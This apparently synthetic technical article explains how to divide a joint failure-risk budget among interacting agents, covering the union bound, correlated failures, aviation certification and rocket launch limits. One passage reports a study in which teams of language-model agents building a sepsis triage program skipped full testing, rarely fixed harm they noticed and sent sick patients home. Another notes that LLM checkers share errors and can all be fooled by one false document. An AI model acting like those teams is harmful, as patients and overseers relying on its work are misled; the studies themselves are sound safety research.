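# How to divide a joint safety risk budget among many interacting AI agents

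## What is a joint risk budget, and why divide it?

A joint risk budget is the highest probability of failure that an operator accepts for a group of agents as a whole, over a stated period or for one mission. The agents may be aircraft, robots or computer programs, as long as each chooses its own actions. Each agent's actions use up some of the shared budget, so it has to be divided into limits that individual agents can act on.

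In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, Ono and Williams (2010) give the example of two unmanned aircraft sent to put out a forest fire. A tanker drops water while a scout watches the fire with its sensors. Losing either aircraft ends the mission, and the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of that. Flying low is dangerous for both aircraft, but it improves the tanker's work more than the scout's data. Ono and Williams therefore argue that the best plan lets the tanker fly low and take most of the permitted risk, while the scout stays high. With an even split, the aircraft would stay within the same 0.1% limit but fight the fire less effectively.

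This choice of who may take how much risk is called risk allocation, and it arises even for a single vehicle. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a racing driver who wants to keep the chance of hitting a wall during the race under 0.1%. A good driver takes that risk at the corner, where cutting close to the wall saves time, and keeps well away from the wall on the straight, where it doesn't.

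### The terms

Let there be N agents, and let F_i be the event that agent i fails, with probability q_i. System failure is the event that at least one agent fails. If S is the joint risk budget, the operator's requirement is

Pr[F_1 or F_2 or … or F_N] ≤ S.

A chance constraint requires that an unwanted event happen with at most a stated probability. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first optimisation problem with such a constraint to 1958. The constraint above is a joint chance constraint because one inequality covers all the agents at once. An individual chance constraint, q_i ≤ δ_i, covers only agent i, whose share of the budget is δ_i.

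How much risk each agent may take depends on how system failure is defined. Defining it as "at least one agent fails" suits missions that need every member. It also means that no q_i can exceed S, since one agent's failure is already a system failure. Ponda, Johnson and How (2012), in *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, instead define mission failure as the team's total score falling short of a promised level. One agent's good luck can then offset another's bad luck, so the individual limits can be far looser. For ten identical agents with normally distributed scores and a mission risk of 1%, their formula lets each agent plan with a 23% chance of missing its own target. Limits this loose are not possible where a single loss ends the mission, as with the two aircraft.

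### Why one limit has to become many

In principle, a single planner could keep the joint constraint undivided by drawing up every agent's plan together and checking the probability that anything at all goes wrong. That check requires an integral over all the uncertain quantities at once, which Geng and Xie list as NP-hard. In practice, this means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Ponda and colleagues point out that central planning also usually needs high bandwidth and reacts slowly when conditions change, and they instead have each agent plan against its own risk allotment. Williams and Ono (2010), in *Decentralized Chance-constrained Finite-horizon Optimal Control for Multi-agent Systems*, accept that a central method can solve the joint problem but object that it scales badly with the number of agents.

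The agents plan separately, and none of them sees the whole system. Limits on each agent don't by themselves keep the total risk within bounds. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes fifty purchasing agents, each free to place orders of up to $50,000, whose owner tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. On an ordinary day the agents buy at different times and the total stays low. Then a supplier's price alert makes it sensible for all of them to buy at once, and fifty orders at the cap come to $2.5 million. Each order correctly passes its own check, but no check tracks the total. Some arithmetic rule has to tie the individual limits to the joint one.

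### The union bound

The usual rule for failure probabilities is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To prove it, let X be the number of agents that fail, and let Y equal 1 if at least one agent fails and 0 otherwise. If no agent fails, X and Y are both 0, and if any agent fails, Y is 1 and X is at least 1. Y therefore never exceeds X, so the average of Y is at most the average of X. The average of Y is the probability of system failure, and the average of X is the sum of the agents' failure probabilities, q_1 + q_2 + … + q_N, because averages add even when the events are dependent.

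Now suppose that every agent keeps to its share, so that q_i ≤ δ_i, and that the shares sum to no more than S. Then

Pr[at least one agent fails] ≤ q_1 + … + q_N ≤ δ_1 + … + δ_N ≤ S,

and the group is within its budget. Each agent needs to know only its own δ_i, and nobody has to calculate how the failures hang together. Geng and Xie call such a replacement a safe approximation, meaning that any plan which passes the individual tests also passes the joint one. Control engineers still rely on the step, for instance in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

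The argument assumes that q_i is the agent's true probability of failure, given what the other agents actually do. If one aircraft's manoeuvre makes another's route more dangerous, the second aircraft must include that added risk in its q_i. Ono and Williams avoid this difficulty by assuming that the budget is the only constraint the agents share.

The condition is simple, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so it can leave slack, which is budget that the agents are not allowed to use even though using it would be safe. Suppose ten agents each have a failure probability of 0.1%. The union bound puts the risk of system failure at 1%. If no two failures can happen together, the actual risk is exactly 1% and there is no slack. If the failures are independent, the actual risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.996%, and the bound is too high by less than 0.005 percentage points. If all ten agents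 fail together or not at all, the actual risk is only 0.1%, and nine-tenths of the budget is slack. Ono and colleagues derive the same three cases in general form. With N constraints, the slack is zero at best and (N − 1)/N of the budget at worst. Under independence it is of the order of S², which hardly matters at the small values of S that operators choose. They expect the slack in most practical problems to be closer to the best case than the worst. However, their examples are collisions of one vehicle with separate obstacles, and agents that share a cause of failure may have more slack.

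The method of Ono and colleagues converts each agent's share of the risk budget, which is a probability, into a safety margin that a pilot or planning program can use. If an agent's position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, limiting its chance of crossing a boundary to δ_i means keeping the planned path a set number of σ away, such as 3.09σ for a share of 0.1% or 2.33σ for 1%. Suppose that each aircraft over the fire has a height error with σ = 10 metres and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only one moment of the flight is dangerous. An even split of the 0.1% gives each aircraft 0.05% and a clearance of about 33 metres. If the tanker instead receives 0.09% and the scout 0.01%, the tanker's clearance falls by about two metres to 31, while the scout's rises by about four to 37. This is worth doing only if flying low matters much more to the tanker than to the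 scout.

### When agents gain unequally from risk

How much an agent gains from extra risk is thus the other half of the problem. A model with three agents is enough to compare ways of dividing the budget. Let each agent have a cost that depends on its share,

J_i = −a_i ln δ_i, with a = (6, 3, 1) and S = 1%,

where cost stands for whatever the operator wants less of, such as time, fuel or burnt forest. The formula is an invented one, but it has the right features. Cost falls as the share grows, so every agent would like more risk than it has. Each further increase helps less than the one before. And as the share approaches zero the cost grows without limit: an agent that may take no risk at all can do no useful work.

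Some agents gain more than others from a larger share of the risk budget. Doubling an agent's share lowers its cost by a_i ln 2, regardless of the starting share. This reduction is about 4.16 for the first agent, 2.08 for the second and 0.69 for the third. Any positive shares that sum to 1% satisfy the limit, including equal shares of a third of a percent, but the total cost depends on the split. Finding the split with the lowest total cost is an optimisation problem.

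Ono and Williams use the term "price of risk" for p, the Lagrange multiplier on the joint constraint. If an agent has to pay p for every unit of risk it takes, it will choose the share δ_i that minimises J_i + pδ_i, and will ask for less as p rises. The price is the same for all agents, however unequal their shares. At the best split, it measures how fast the lowest attainable total cost would fall if the operator raised S slightly.

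### Probability, expected cost and money at risk

Some methods that claim to divide a risk budget limit an expected cost rather than a probability. This is common in work on learning agents, where an agent collects penalty points for unsafe behaviour and its average per episode must stay below a threshold. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, show how much such an average can hide. With a threshold of 25, a policy that collects no points in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 points in each of the other ten passes with an average of 10, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the threshold. A mean of at most 25 ensures that no more than a quarter of episodes reach 100 points, but a quarter is far more than 0.1%. The two kinds of budget coincide only if each failure scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, because the average score is then the failure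 probability.

A budget can limit the amount of money at risk. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge each purchase the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery, calculated at a chosen confidence level such as 95%. This is close to value at risk in finance, the loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability. Value at risk limits the size of the loss at a fixed probability, whereas a chance constraint limits the probability of a defined failure.

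These quantities add up differently, which affects how far one can trust a division. Expected costs add exactly. The sum of the failure probabilities is never lower than the probability of at least one failure, a result known as the union bound. The sum of the values at risk can be lower than the value at risk of the whole, a defect that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge in their own measure. For example, if two independent orders each have a 4% chance of losing $50,000, each has a value at risk of zero at 95% confidence, so the two values sum to zero. But the chance that at least one order loses the money is 7.8%, so the value at risk of the pair is $50,000.

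### The main ways of dividing

The oldest way to divide a joint risk budget is to fix the shares in advance. Certification of large aircraft does something similar. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, limits the probability of each catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour, a figure that goes back to the Concorde programme. A central planner that knows every agent's costs can instead optimise the shares, often together with the plans themselves. In a market for risk, a coordinator that does not know the agents' plans announces a price, the agents reply with the amount of risk they want, and the price is adjusted until the requests match the budget. Agents can also learn to respect a limit by trial and error. In *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), for example, a penalty on the team's shared cost grows during training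 whenever that cost is above its threshold. The budget can also stay undivided, with a trusted program that deducts the risk of each proposed action from the joint budget before the action goes ahead and refuses any action that would exceed what remains.

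## What if the agents' failures are linked?

Adding up the shares is the right rule when one agent's failure is enough to bring down the system. But a system can also fail because the agents' total falls short, or only when several agents fail at once, and the same joint budget then allows very different shares. The table gives the largest equal share for each of two agents with a joint budget S of 1%, first if things go wrong for them independently and then if whatever goes wrong for one always goes wrong for the other.

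| The system fails when | Share if independent | Share if always together |
|---|---|---|
| either agent fails | 0.5% | 1% |
| the sum of two normally distributed scores falls short | 5% | 1% |
| both agents fail | 10% | 1% |

Agents that always fail together amount to one agent, so each may take the whole risk budget, whatever the structure. An operator who wrongly assumes that their failures are independent leaves half the budget unused in the top row. In the rows below, the same mistake makes the joint risk five or ten times the budget.

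### When one failure is enough

The union bound stays valid when failures are linked, but overlapping failures leave slack. Baker and Toomey (2016), in *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, looked for a way to recover it. Their problem was to keep the voltage below its limit at every point of a grid with many solar panels. If all N failures happen at once, the plain sum counts that one event N times, which is N − 1 times too many. They subtract the excess:

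Pr[at least one fails] ≤ q_1 + … + q_N − (N − 1) · Pr[all N fail].

In the earlier example of ten agents that always fail together, this gives the correct risk, 1% − 9 × 0.1% = 0.1%. However, the correction only accounts for cases where all the agents fail together. If nine agents fail together and the tenth fails independently, the actual risk is 0.2%, but the formula still gives almost 1%. The formula also requires the probability that all the agents fail at once, which Baker and Toomey estimate by sampling. Their fallback uses only the individual probabilities, but when these are small, as they are in any safety budget, it usually gives no improvement over the ordinary union bound. Recovering slack therefore requires information about joint failures, which the union bound does not.

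### When a total falls short

The rule of Ponda and colleagues, for missions that depend on the team's total score, follows in a few steps when the agents are identical. Suppose that each agent's score is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of the others. An agent with share δ promises the score that it will miss with probability δ:

y = μ + σΦ⁻¹(δ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For shares under one half, Φ⁻¹(δ) is negative, so the agent promises less than its average score. The team promises the sum of these scores, Nμ + NσΦ⁻¹(δ). Its actual total has mean Nμ but a standard deviation of only √N·σ, because the agents' luck partly cancels out. Measured in standard deviations of the total, the promise sits at √N·Φ⁻¹(δ), and the team misses it with probability Φ(√N·Φ⁻¹(δ)). Setting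 this equal to S and solving for the share gives

δ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(S)/√N).

With S = 5% and N = 6, Φ⁻¹(S) is −1.645. Dividing by √6 gives −0.67, which corresponds to a share of about 25% for each agent. Splitting the budget into sixths would give each agent 0.83%. Agents that planned to that limit would promise so little that the team would fall short only about twice in a billion missions.

When the agents differ in variability, the factor 1/√N becomes C = √(σ_1² + … + σ_N²)/(σ_1 + … + σ_N). C ranges from 1/√N, when all agents are equally variable, to 1, when a single agent accounts for all the uncertainty. In the latter case, no other agent can offset its bad outcomes, and the share falls back to S.

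Ponda and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated mission with six unmanned aircraft and 60 tasks, where late work earned less and both flying speeds and task durations were uncertain. Some aircraft were fast but erratic and others slow but steady, so the researchers set C to √(2/N), which at S = 5% gives each aircraft a risk limit of about 17%. Without the adjustment, the team took far less risk than the operator allowed and scored lower. The adjustment brought the actual risk closer to the permitted level and raised the scores to match those of a central planner that assigned tasks one at a time.

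*Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, 2012) reports a fuller set of runs. Its baseline allowed each aircraft a risk of S, six times an equal split, and was still too cautious. By the formula, six agents at 5% risk each produce a team risk of only 0.003%. Ponda also replaced the normal distribution for individual scores with two skewed ones. All three versions performed about equally well, so the shape of the individual distributions evidently matters little once six scores are added together.

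In these runs, one rule for the mixed team gave erratic aircraft larger shares and steady ones smaller shares, and it scored well below the rules that treated all aircraft alike. Some aircraft planned too boldly and others too timidly. An unequal split still helps in the case of the tanker and the scout because it is based on what each aircraft gains from risk, whereas Ponda's rule depended only on how much each aircraft's score varied.

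The whole gain rests on independence. Let every pair of scores have correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent scores and 1 for scores that move in lockstep. The variance of the total is then Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ), and the derivation goes through as before with N replaced by an effective number of agents,

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the same formula, which comes from survey statistics, to count how many independent opinions a panel of language models contains. For six agents and S = 5% it gives:

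| Correlation ρ | Effective number of agents | Share that keeps the team at 5% | Team risk if every agent keeps a 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 21% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 14% | 15% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 7% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 25% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The rows at 0.1 and 0.3 mark the range it gives as usual for human forecasters. Agents doing other work may have less correlated errors, but six trading or purchasing agents that act on such forecasts would offset bad luck hardly better than a single agent. Adding more agents wouldn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.3 here.

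### When several agents must fail

Redundant checkers are the most common example of a system that fails only when several agents do. Suppose that two checkers inspect each proposed action and that either can stop it. If each misses 1% of harmful actions, the pair misses 0.01% when their errors are independent and 1% when they are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for anything in between:

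Pr[both miss] = q_1q_2 + ρ√(q_1(1 − q_1)q_2(1 − q_2)).

For the two checkers this is 0.01% + ρ × 0.99%, so a correlation of just 0.01 doubles the rate expected if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight language models judge the same true and false claims, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. At that correlation, the two checkers would both miss 0.26% of harmful actions, 26 times the rate under independence. An operator who accepts a joint miss rate of 1% could let each checker miss 10% under independence, but only 3.6% at a correlation of 0.25.

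The benefit of buying the two checkers from different developers may depend on how accurate they are. Using one way of reading models' judgements from their internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and they call the benefit largely illusory. It may be larger for better checkers. Their models were wrong so often that the product q_1q_2, which diversity cannot remove, made up about half of the joint errors. For checkers that each miss 1%, almost all the joint risk comes from correlation, and the same drop in correlation would cut that risk from 0.37% to 0.27%. It is unclear whether accurate models have correlations that low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite tendency: when two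 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate or came from the same developer.

With three or more agents, pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents each fail half the time. In one case the number of failures is always even, so either none fails or exactly two do. In another it is always odd, so either one fails or all three do. Each case has four possible patterns, all equally likely. Any two agents fail independently in both cases, but all three fail together a quarter of the time in the second and never in the first. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this limit of pairwise correlations is general and measures its effect. All 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every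 pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the uncertainty range around the 5.2% is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Kohli's panel shows a similar excess in judging whether one sentence follows from another. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

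Reliability engineers have long accounted for linked failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause disables the whole redundant group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default model in safety standards such as IEC 61508. If the beta factor is 10%, two checkers that each miss 1% will both miss about 0.11%. A third checker lowers this to 0.10%, and adding more cannot lower it below that.

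The common causes of linked failures are often mundane. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's classic experiment, in which programs written by separate teams could fail together. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue pipeline in which two supposedly independent checks shared an error because both imported the same definitions. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) compares two remedies in a simulation where three reviewers voted on evidence that was sometimes faulty, and two approvals were enough. Giving the reviewers different underlying models barely changed the rate of unsafe approvals, from 97.3% to 96.8%, while giving them separate paths to the evidence cut it to 6.7%. The simulation's programmers built the shared fault into the evidence, so the size of the effect reflects their design. Still, the simulation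 shows that using different models does not protect against a false document that every reviewer reads.

Whatever combines the agents' answers can also fail, and that failure alone is enough to cause harm. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read official pages on chemicals and vote on which hazard warnings applied. On substances with several warnings, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69, and the worst made 30 in 70. With a nearly perfect vote counter, they estimate a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone and 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle one. If the counter fails 5% of the time, the estimate for the vote rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and most of the advantage over the middle model disappears. Nine substances are too few to establish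 these rates firmly, but the need to budget for the counter doesn't depend on them. By the union bound, the operator has to subtract the counter's share of the risk from the budget first, and only the remainder can benefit from redundancy.

If an operator knows nothing about dependence, the only safe assumption is that the second checker also misses everything the better one misses, so one checker has to meet the whole budget by itself. Evidence of independence takes many trials to collect. Showing with 95% confidence that one checker misses at most 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, while showing directly that a pair misses at most 0.01% takes about 30,000. Gorbett and colleagues offer an easier, partial test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They put two opposite claims to both models, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its reverse. If both models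 accept both claims, they certainly share an error. This gives a lower limit on shared error, which can expose a false assumption of independence but can't justify allowing either checker a higher miss rate.

### When one agent's risk depends on another's behaviour

Unlike correlation, interaction changes each agent's own failure probability, so testing an agent on its own can understate the q_i that the union bound needs. The problem is worse when the agents have different owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls reach.

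Each collision involves two agents. If both count it in full against their shares, the sum of the q_i is twice the sum of the collision probabilities, and half the budget goes unused. Counting each collision against only one of the pair, or half against each, avoids this. The agents also have to decide who gets out of the way, usually with a control barrier function. This is a measure of safety, such as the gap between two robots beyond some minimum distance, together with a rule that the measure may not shrink too fast. Suppose the gap may shrink by at most a fifth of its current size per second. Two robots with a 10-metre gap may then approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second. They can split this evenly, or a heavy robot can take 1.5 and leave 0.5 to a nimble one. The permitted closing speed is itself a joint budget, and the gap never reaches zero as long as both robots keep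 to their shares.

Researchers call the split a responsibility allocation. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to deviate from its desired behavior to avoid a collision. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, connect responsibility with the agents' social preferences, and their *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (2023) makes the allocation dynamic. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, learn from real driving data how responsibility varies with the scene. They want to keep autonomous cars from being overly cautious, as they would be if they assumed the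 worst about every other driver. But a learned allocation predicts what others usually do, so when a driver does less than usual, the combined effort to avoid a collision falls short.

Robots under common control can simply be assigned their duties. In *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026), Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues solve a central optimisation problem to assign responsibility for avoiding each potential collision, and each agent then enforces only its own constraints. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) assigns responsibility by auction instead. Both methods are meant to spare agents needless effort. Autenrieb and colleagues object in particular that agents which all avoid each other react redundantly and move too cautiously.

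That redundancy can reduce the joint risk, though. Suppose that each of two aircraft fails to carry out an avoiding manoeuvre 1% of the time, and that either manoeuvre would be enough to prevent a collision. If both have the duty, the collision rate ranges from 0.01% of encounters if their failures are independent to 1% if they always fail together. If only one has the duty, a single failure is enough to cause a collision, so the rate is 1%. The responsible aircraft's share of the risk budget has to cover any increase.

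Chains of language-model agents pass on errors in place of physical danger. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish three outcomes when one agent hands its answer to another: the receiver may adopt an error, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let a be the probability that the receiver errs after a correct input and b the probability that it errs after a wrong one. If the sender errs with probability q, the receiver errs with probability

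(1 − q)a + qb.

If four agents work in sequence, and each errs 2% of the time on clean inputs (a) and 80% of the time when the agent before it has erred (b), then the first agent errs 2% of the time, the second 3.6%, the third 4.8% and the last 5.7%. Testing the last agent only on clean inputs would show a 2% error rate.

Ganguly and colleagues' method, IE-Prop, estimates how likely each answer in a finished exchange is to be wrong, with separate effects for correct and incorrect senders. It doesn't measure how often errors spread. They tested it on groups of four small models that answered school mathematics, medical and other questions. Across the three ways of arranging the agents, it ranked wrong final answers above right ones more reliably than a method that used only the last agent's text, by about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. IE-Prop can pick out answers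 to rerun or send to a person, but it can't set a share of the risk budget in advance because it needs the receiver's answer first.

### Can conditional limits restore the sum?

One way to handle interaction is to make each agent's limit conditional, so that the agent fails with probability at most δ_i if the others behave in a stated way. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. In the chain of four agents, each agent guarantees an error rate of at most 2% when its input is correct. These limits sum to 8%, just above the 7.8% probability (1 − 0.98⁴) that at least one agent introduces an error. Adding the four actual error rates would instead give 16%, because that sum counts inherited errors again at every step.

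This argument works whenever the promises have an order. If any promise is broken, some agent must have been the first to break one. The probability that agent i is the first is at most δ_i, because every agent before it kept its promise. Only one agent can be first in a chain, so these probabilities add up to the risk of any breach, which is therefore at most δ_1 + … + δ_N even if the agents' failures are not independent.

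Without an order, the sum of the agents' limits can fail completely as a bound. Suppose that two delivery robots each promise not to enter a doorway as long as the other keeps the same promise. On 5% of days a network fault makes both drive in, and on all other days both keep their promises. Whenever one robot keeps its promise the other does too, so each has a conditional failure probability of zero. Their limits therefore sum to zero, yet they collide on 5% of days. To fix this, every condition should refer only to the past. At each moment, given that no agent has broken a promise so far, agent i breaks its own with at most a stated probability. The network fault then counts against both robots. The union bound holds even when several agents break their promises at the same moment, so the sum of the limits over all agents and moments is again a valid bound.

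Some assumptions concern people or machines that never agreed to the contract. If these assumptions fail with probability r, the agents' limits may sum to no more than S − r. The promises must also be complete, meaning that the system is safe whenever every agent keeps its promises.

In experiments, teams of language models have fallen short on completeness. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview,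 the most capable model in the comparison, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it once they had noticed. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap between the two groups. The manager had divided the job into eight modules, and a programmer could finish a module correctly while the assembled program sent sick patients home. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the same differences appeared but explained the gap less well. Both results come from one developer's models and measure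 a choice between competing goals, not a failure probability.

Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. When everyone shares a duty equally, each may expect someone else to act, as when two aircraft each expect the other to turn. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any module, helped more often, so a duty apparently works better when one programmer owns it. The most dependable repair combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

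An operator also can't account for the effect of other agents by adding a fixed allowance to a solo test result, because the gap between solo and team behaviour can change with the task. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender task. An operator who bases an agent's share of the risk budget on how it behaves alone needs to test it again in the team, on the task the team will do.

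## How can a central authority set the shares?

The simplest central method is a rule that fixes every share in advance, regardless of how each agent would use a larger one. Regulators have long used such rules for aircraft and rockets, and their experience shows that a fixed split is convenient but wasteful. An authority that knows more about the agents can calculate a better split.

### Equal shares in aircraft certification

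Aircraft certification divides the budget among failure conditions instead of agents. A catastrophic failure condition is a fault, or a combination of faults, that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Any one of these conditions would cause a disaster by itself, so their probabilities add up just as the agents' do.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance numbered AC 25.1309-1B, traces the shares to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of such accidents came from the aircraft's systems. For the systems, that gave a joint budget of

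S = 10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

Checking an aircraft directly against S would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulator came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

δ = 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The European regulator, EASA, gives the same derivation in its guidance on paragraph 25.1309, part of *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. EASA says the figure of a hundred was "assumed, arbitrarily", because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until they have analysed all its systems together. With a fixed share, engineers can judge a brake failure before anyone has finished work on the autopilot.

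An equal split can exceed the budget if an aircraft has more catastrophic conditions than assumed. With 300 conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the budget. The equal split also ignores how hard each condition is to prevent. If designers can easily reduce one condition to 10⁻¹², they can't transfer the unused allowance to another that they can't get below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

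The union bound holds even when conditions are linked, but the probability of each condition can depend on whether the failures behind it are independent. The FAA rarely accepts that a single failure is improbable enough, so a catastrophic condition normally requires several failures. Two redundant channels that each fail with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour just meet the share if they fail independently. If 1% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both (a beta factor of 1%), the risk is about 300 times the share. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of parts installed close together, of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and of design or maintenance errors that could affect several parts.

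The current guidance keeps the 10⁻⁹ but no longer ties it firmly to the original total. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It also accepts a calculated value up to three times higher as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, so a hundred conditions at that level could total three times the original budget. Meeting the number is also not enough. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not help an applicant if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA keeps the old values because aircraft designed under the whole package have proved acceptably safe. That record supports the package as a whole, but it can't establish that a hundred equal shares were the right division.

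EASA also limits how unevenly the risk may fall within one condition. Some faults stay hidden until something else breaks. A hidden fault with a 10% chance of being present, combined with a visible failure at 10⁻⁸ per hour, would meet the 10⁻⁹ limit, yet one flight in ten would be a single failure away from catastrophe. For catastrophes that take two failures, EASA requires the probabilities of all the hidden faults that could combine with a given visible failure to sum to at most 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden fault is present, the remaining risk must also be at most about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

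### Pooling the limits for rocket launches

For commercial rocket launches, the FAA first set a separate limit for each hazard and later merged the limits. It measures risk as the expected number of people seriously injured per launch. Because this is an average rather than a probability, the contributions of different hazards add exactly. From 2006, falling debris, toxic gas and the distant blast wave each had a limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches.

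The agency explained the problem with separate limits in a proposal published in the Federal Register (2014). They allowed a rocket with a risk of exactly 30 per million from each of the three hazards, 90 in total, but prohibited one with 31 from debris and zero from the other two, which was about a third as dangerous. The limits applied to each way people might get hurt, although what mattered was the total number who might be hurt.

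The FAA had called a single total "ideal" years earlier but had not adopted one. Its first proposal, in 2000, capped the combined risk from debris, toxic gas and blast at 30 per million, and companies objected that this was too low. The agency had no launch record to justify a higher total. It also doubted that injuries from the three hazards could be added, partly because cautious analysts make different assumptions for each. For blast, they assume everyone is indoors, near glass that may shatter, but for toxic gas they assume some people are outside.

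By 2014 both obstacles had become smaller. The US Air Force, after more than 5,000 launches, had moved to a combined limit of 100 per million in 2010, and NASA had done the same. The FAA also pointed out that unlike injuries could be added in a common unit, since each calculation counts only injuries of level 3 ("serious") or higher on a six-level medical scale. Any pooled budget needs such a unit, because risk can move from one use to another only if it is measured the same way in both.

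The separate limits had also become unworkable. Every commercial mission to the International Space Station had needed a waiver. For the launch of SpaceX's 2012 mission, the estimated casualties per million were between 98 and 121 from debris, less than 10 from toxic gas and practically zero from the blast wave. At least 50 of the 90 permitted casualties per million were therefore unused, while debris was at more than three times its own limit. Pooling the limits would not have been enough for this launch, which also needed a budget larger than the old total of 90.

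The final rule, the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), provided both. It replaced the three limits of 30 per million with a single limit of 100 per million (1 × 10⁻⁴). On paper, the permitted total rose by a ninth, but the most that a single hazard could contribute more than tripled. The authority now sets the total, and the launch company, which knows what each precaution costs, decides how to divide it. The FAA estimated that needing fewer waivers would save the industry and the government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million. A separate limit of one in a million per hazard still caps the risk to each member of the public, so a company cannot concentrate the pooled risk on a few people near the launch site.

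In practice the total rose by more than a ninth, because the rule's limit has only one significant digit and an estimate of 149 per million rounds down to 1 × 10⁻⁴. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risk, objected that this amounted to a 50% increase over Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 100 from 149. Even for the Delta II rocket, with nine failures in 227 launches, valid methods give a probability of failure per mission anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. This uncertainty is a good reason not to trust the second digit of any one estimate, but it doesn't explain why the rounding should always favour the launch company. Over many launches, a threshold of 149 permits more risk than one of 100.

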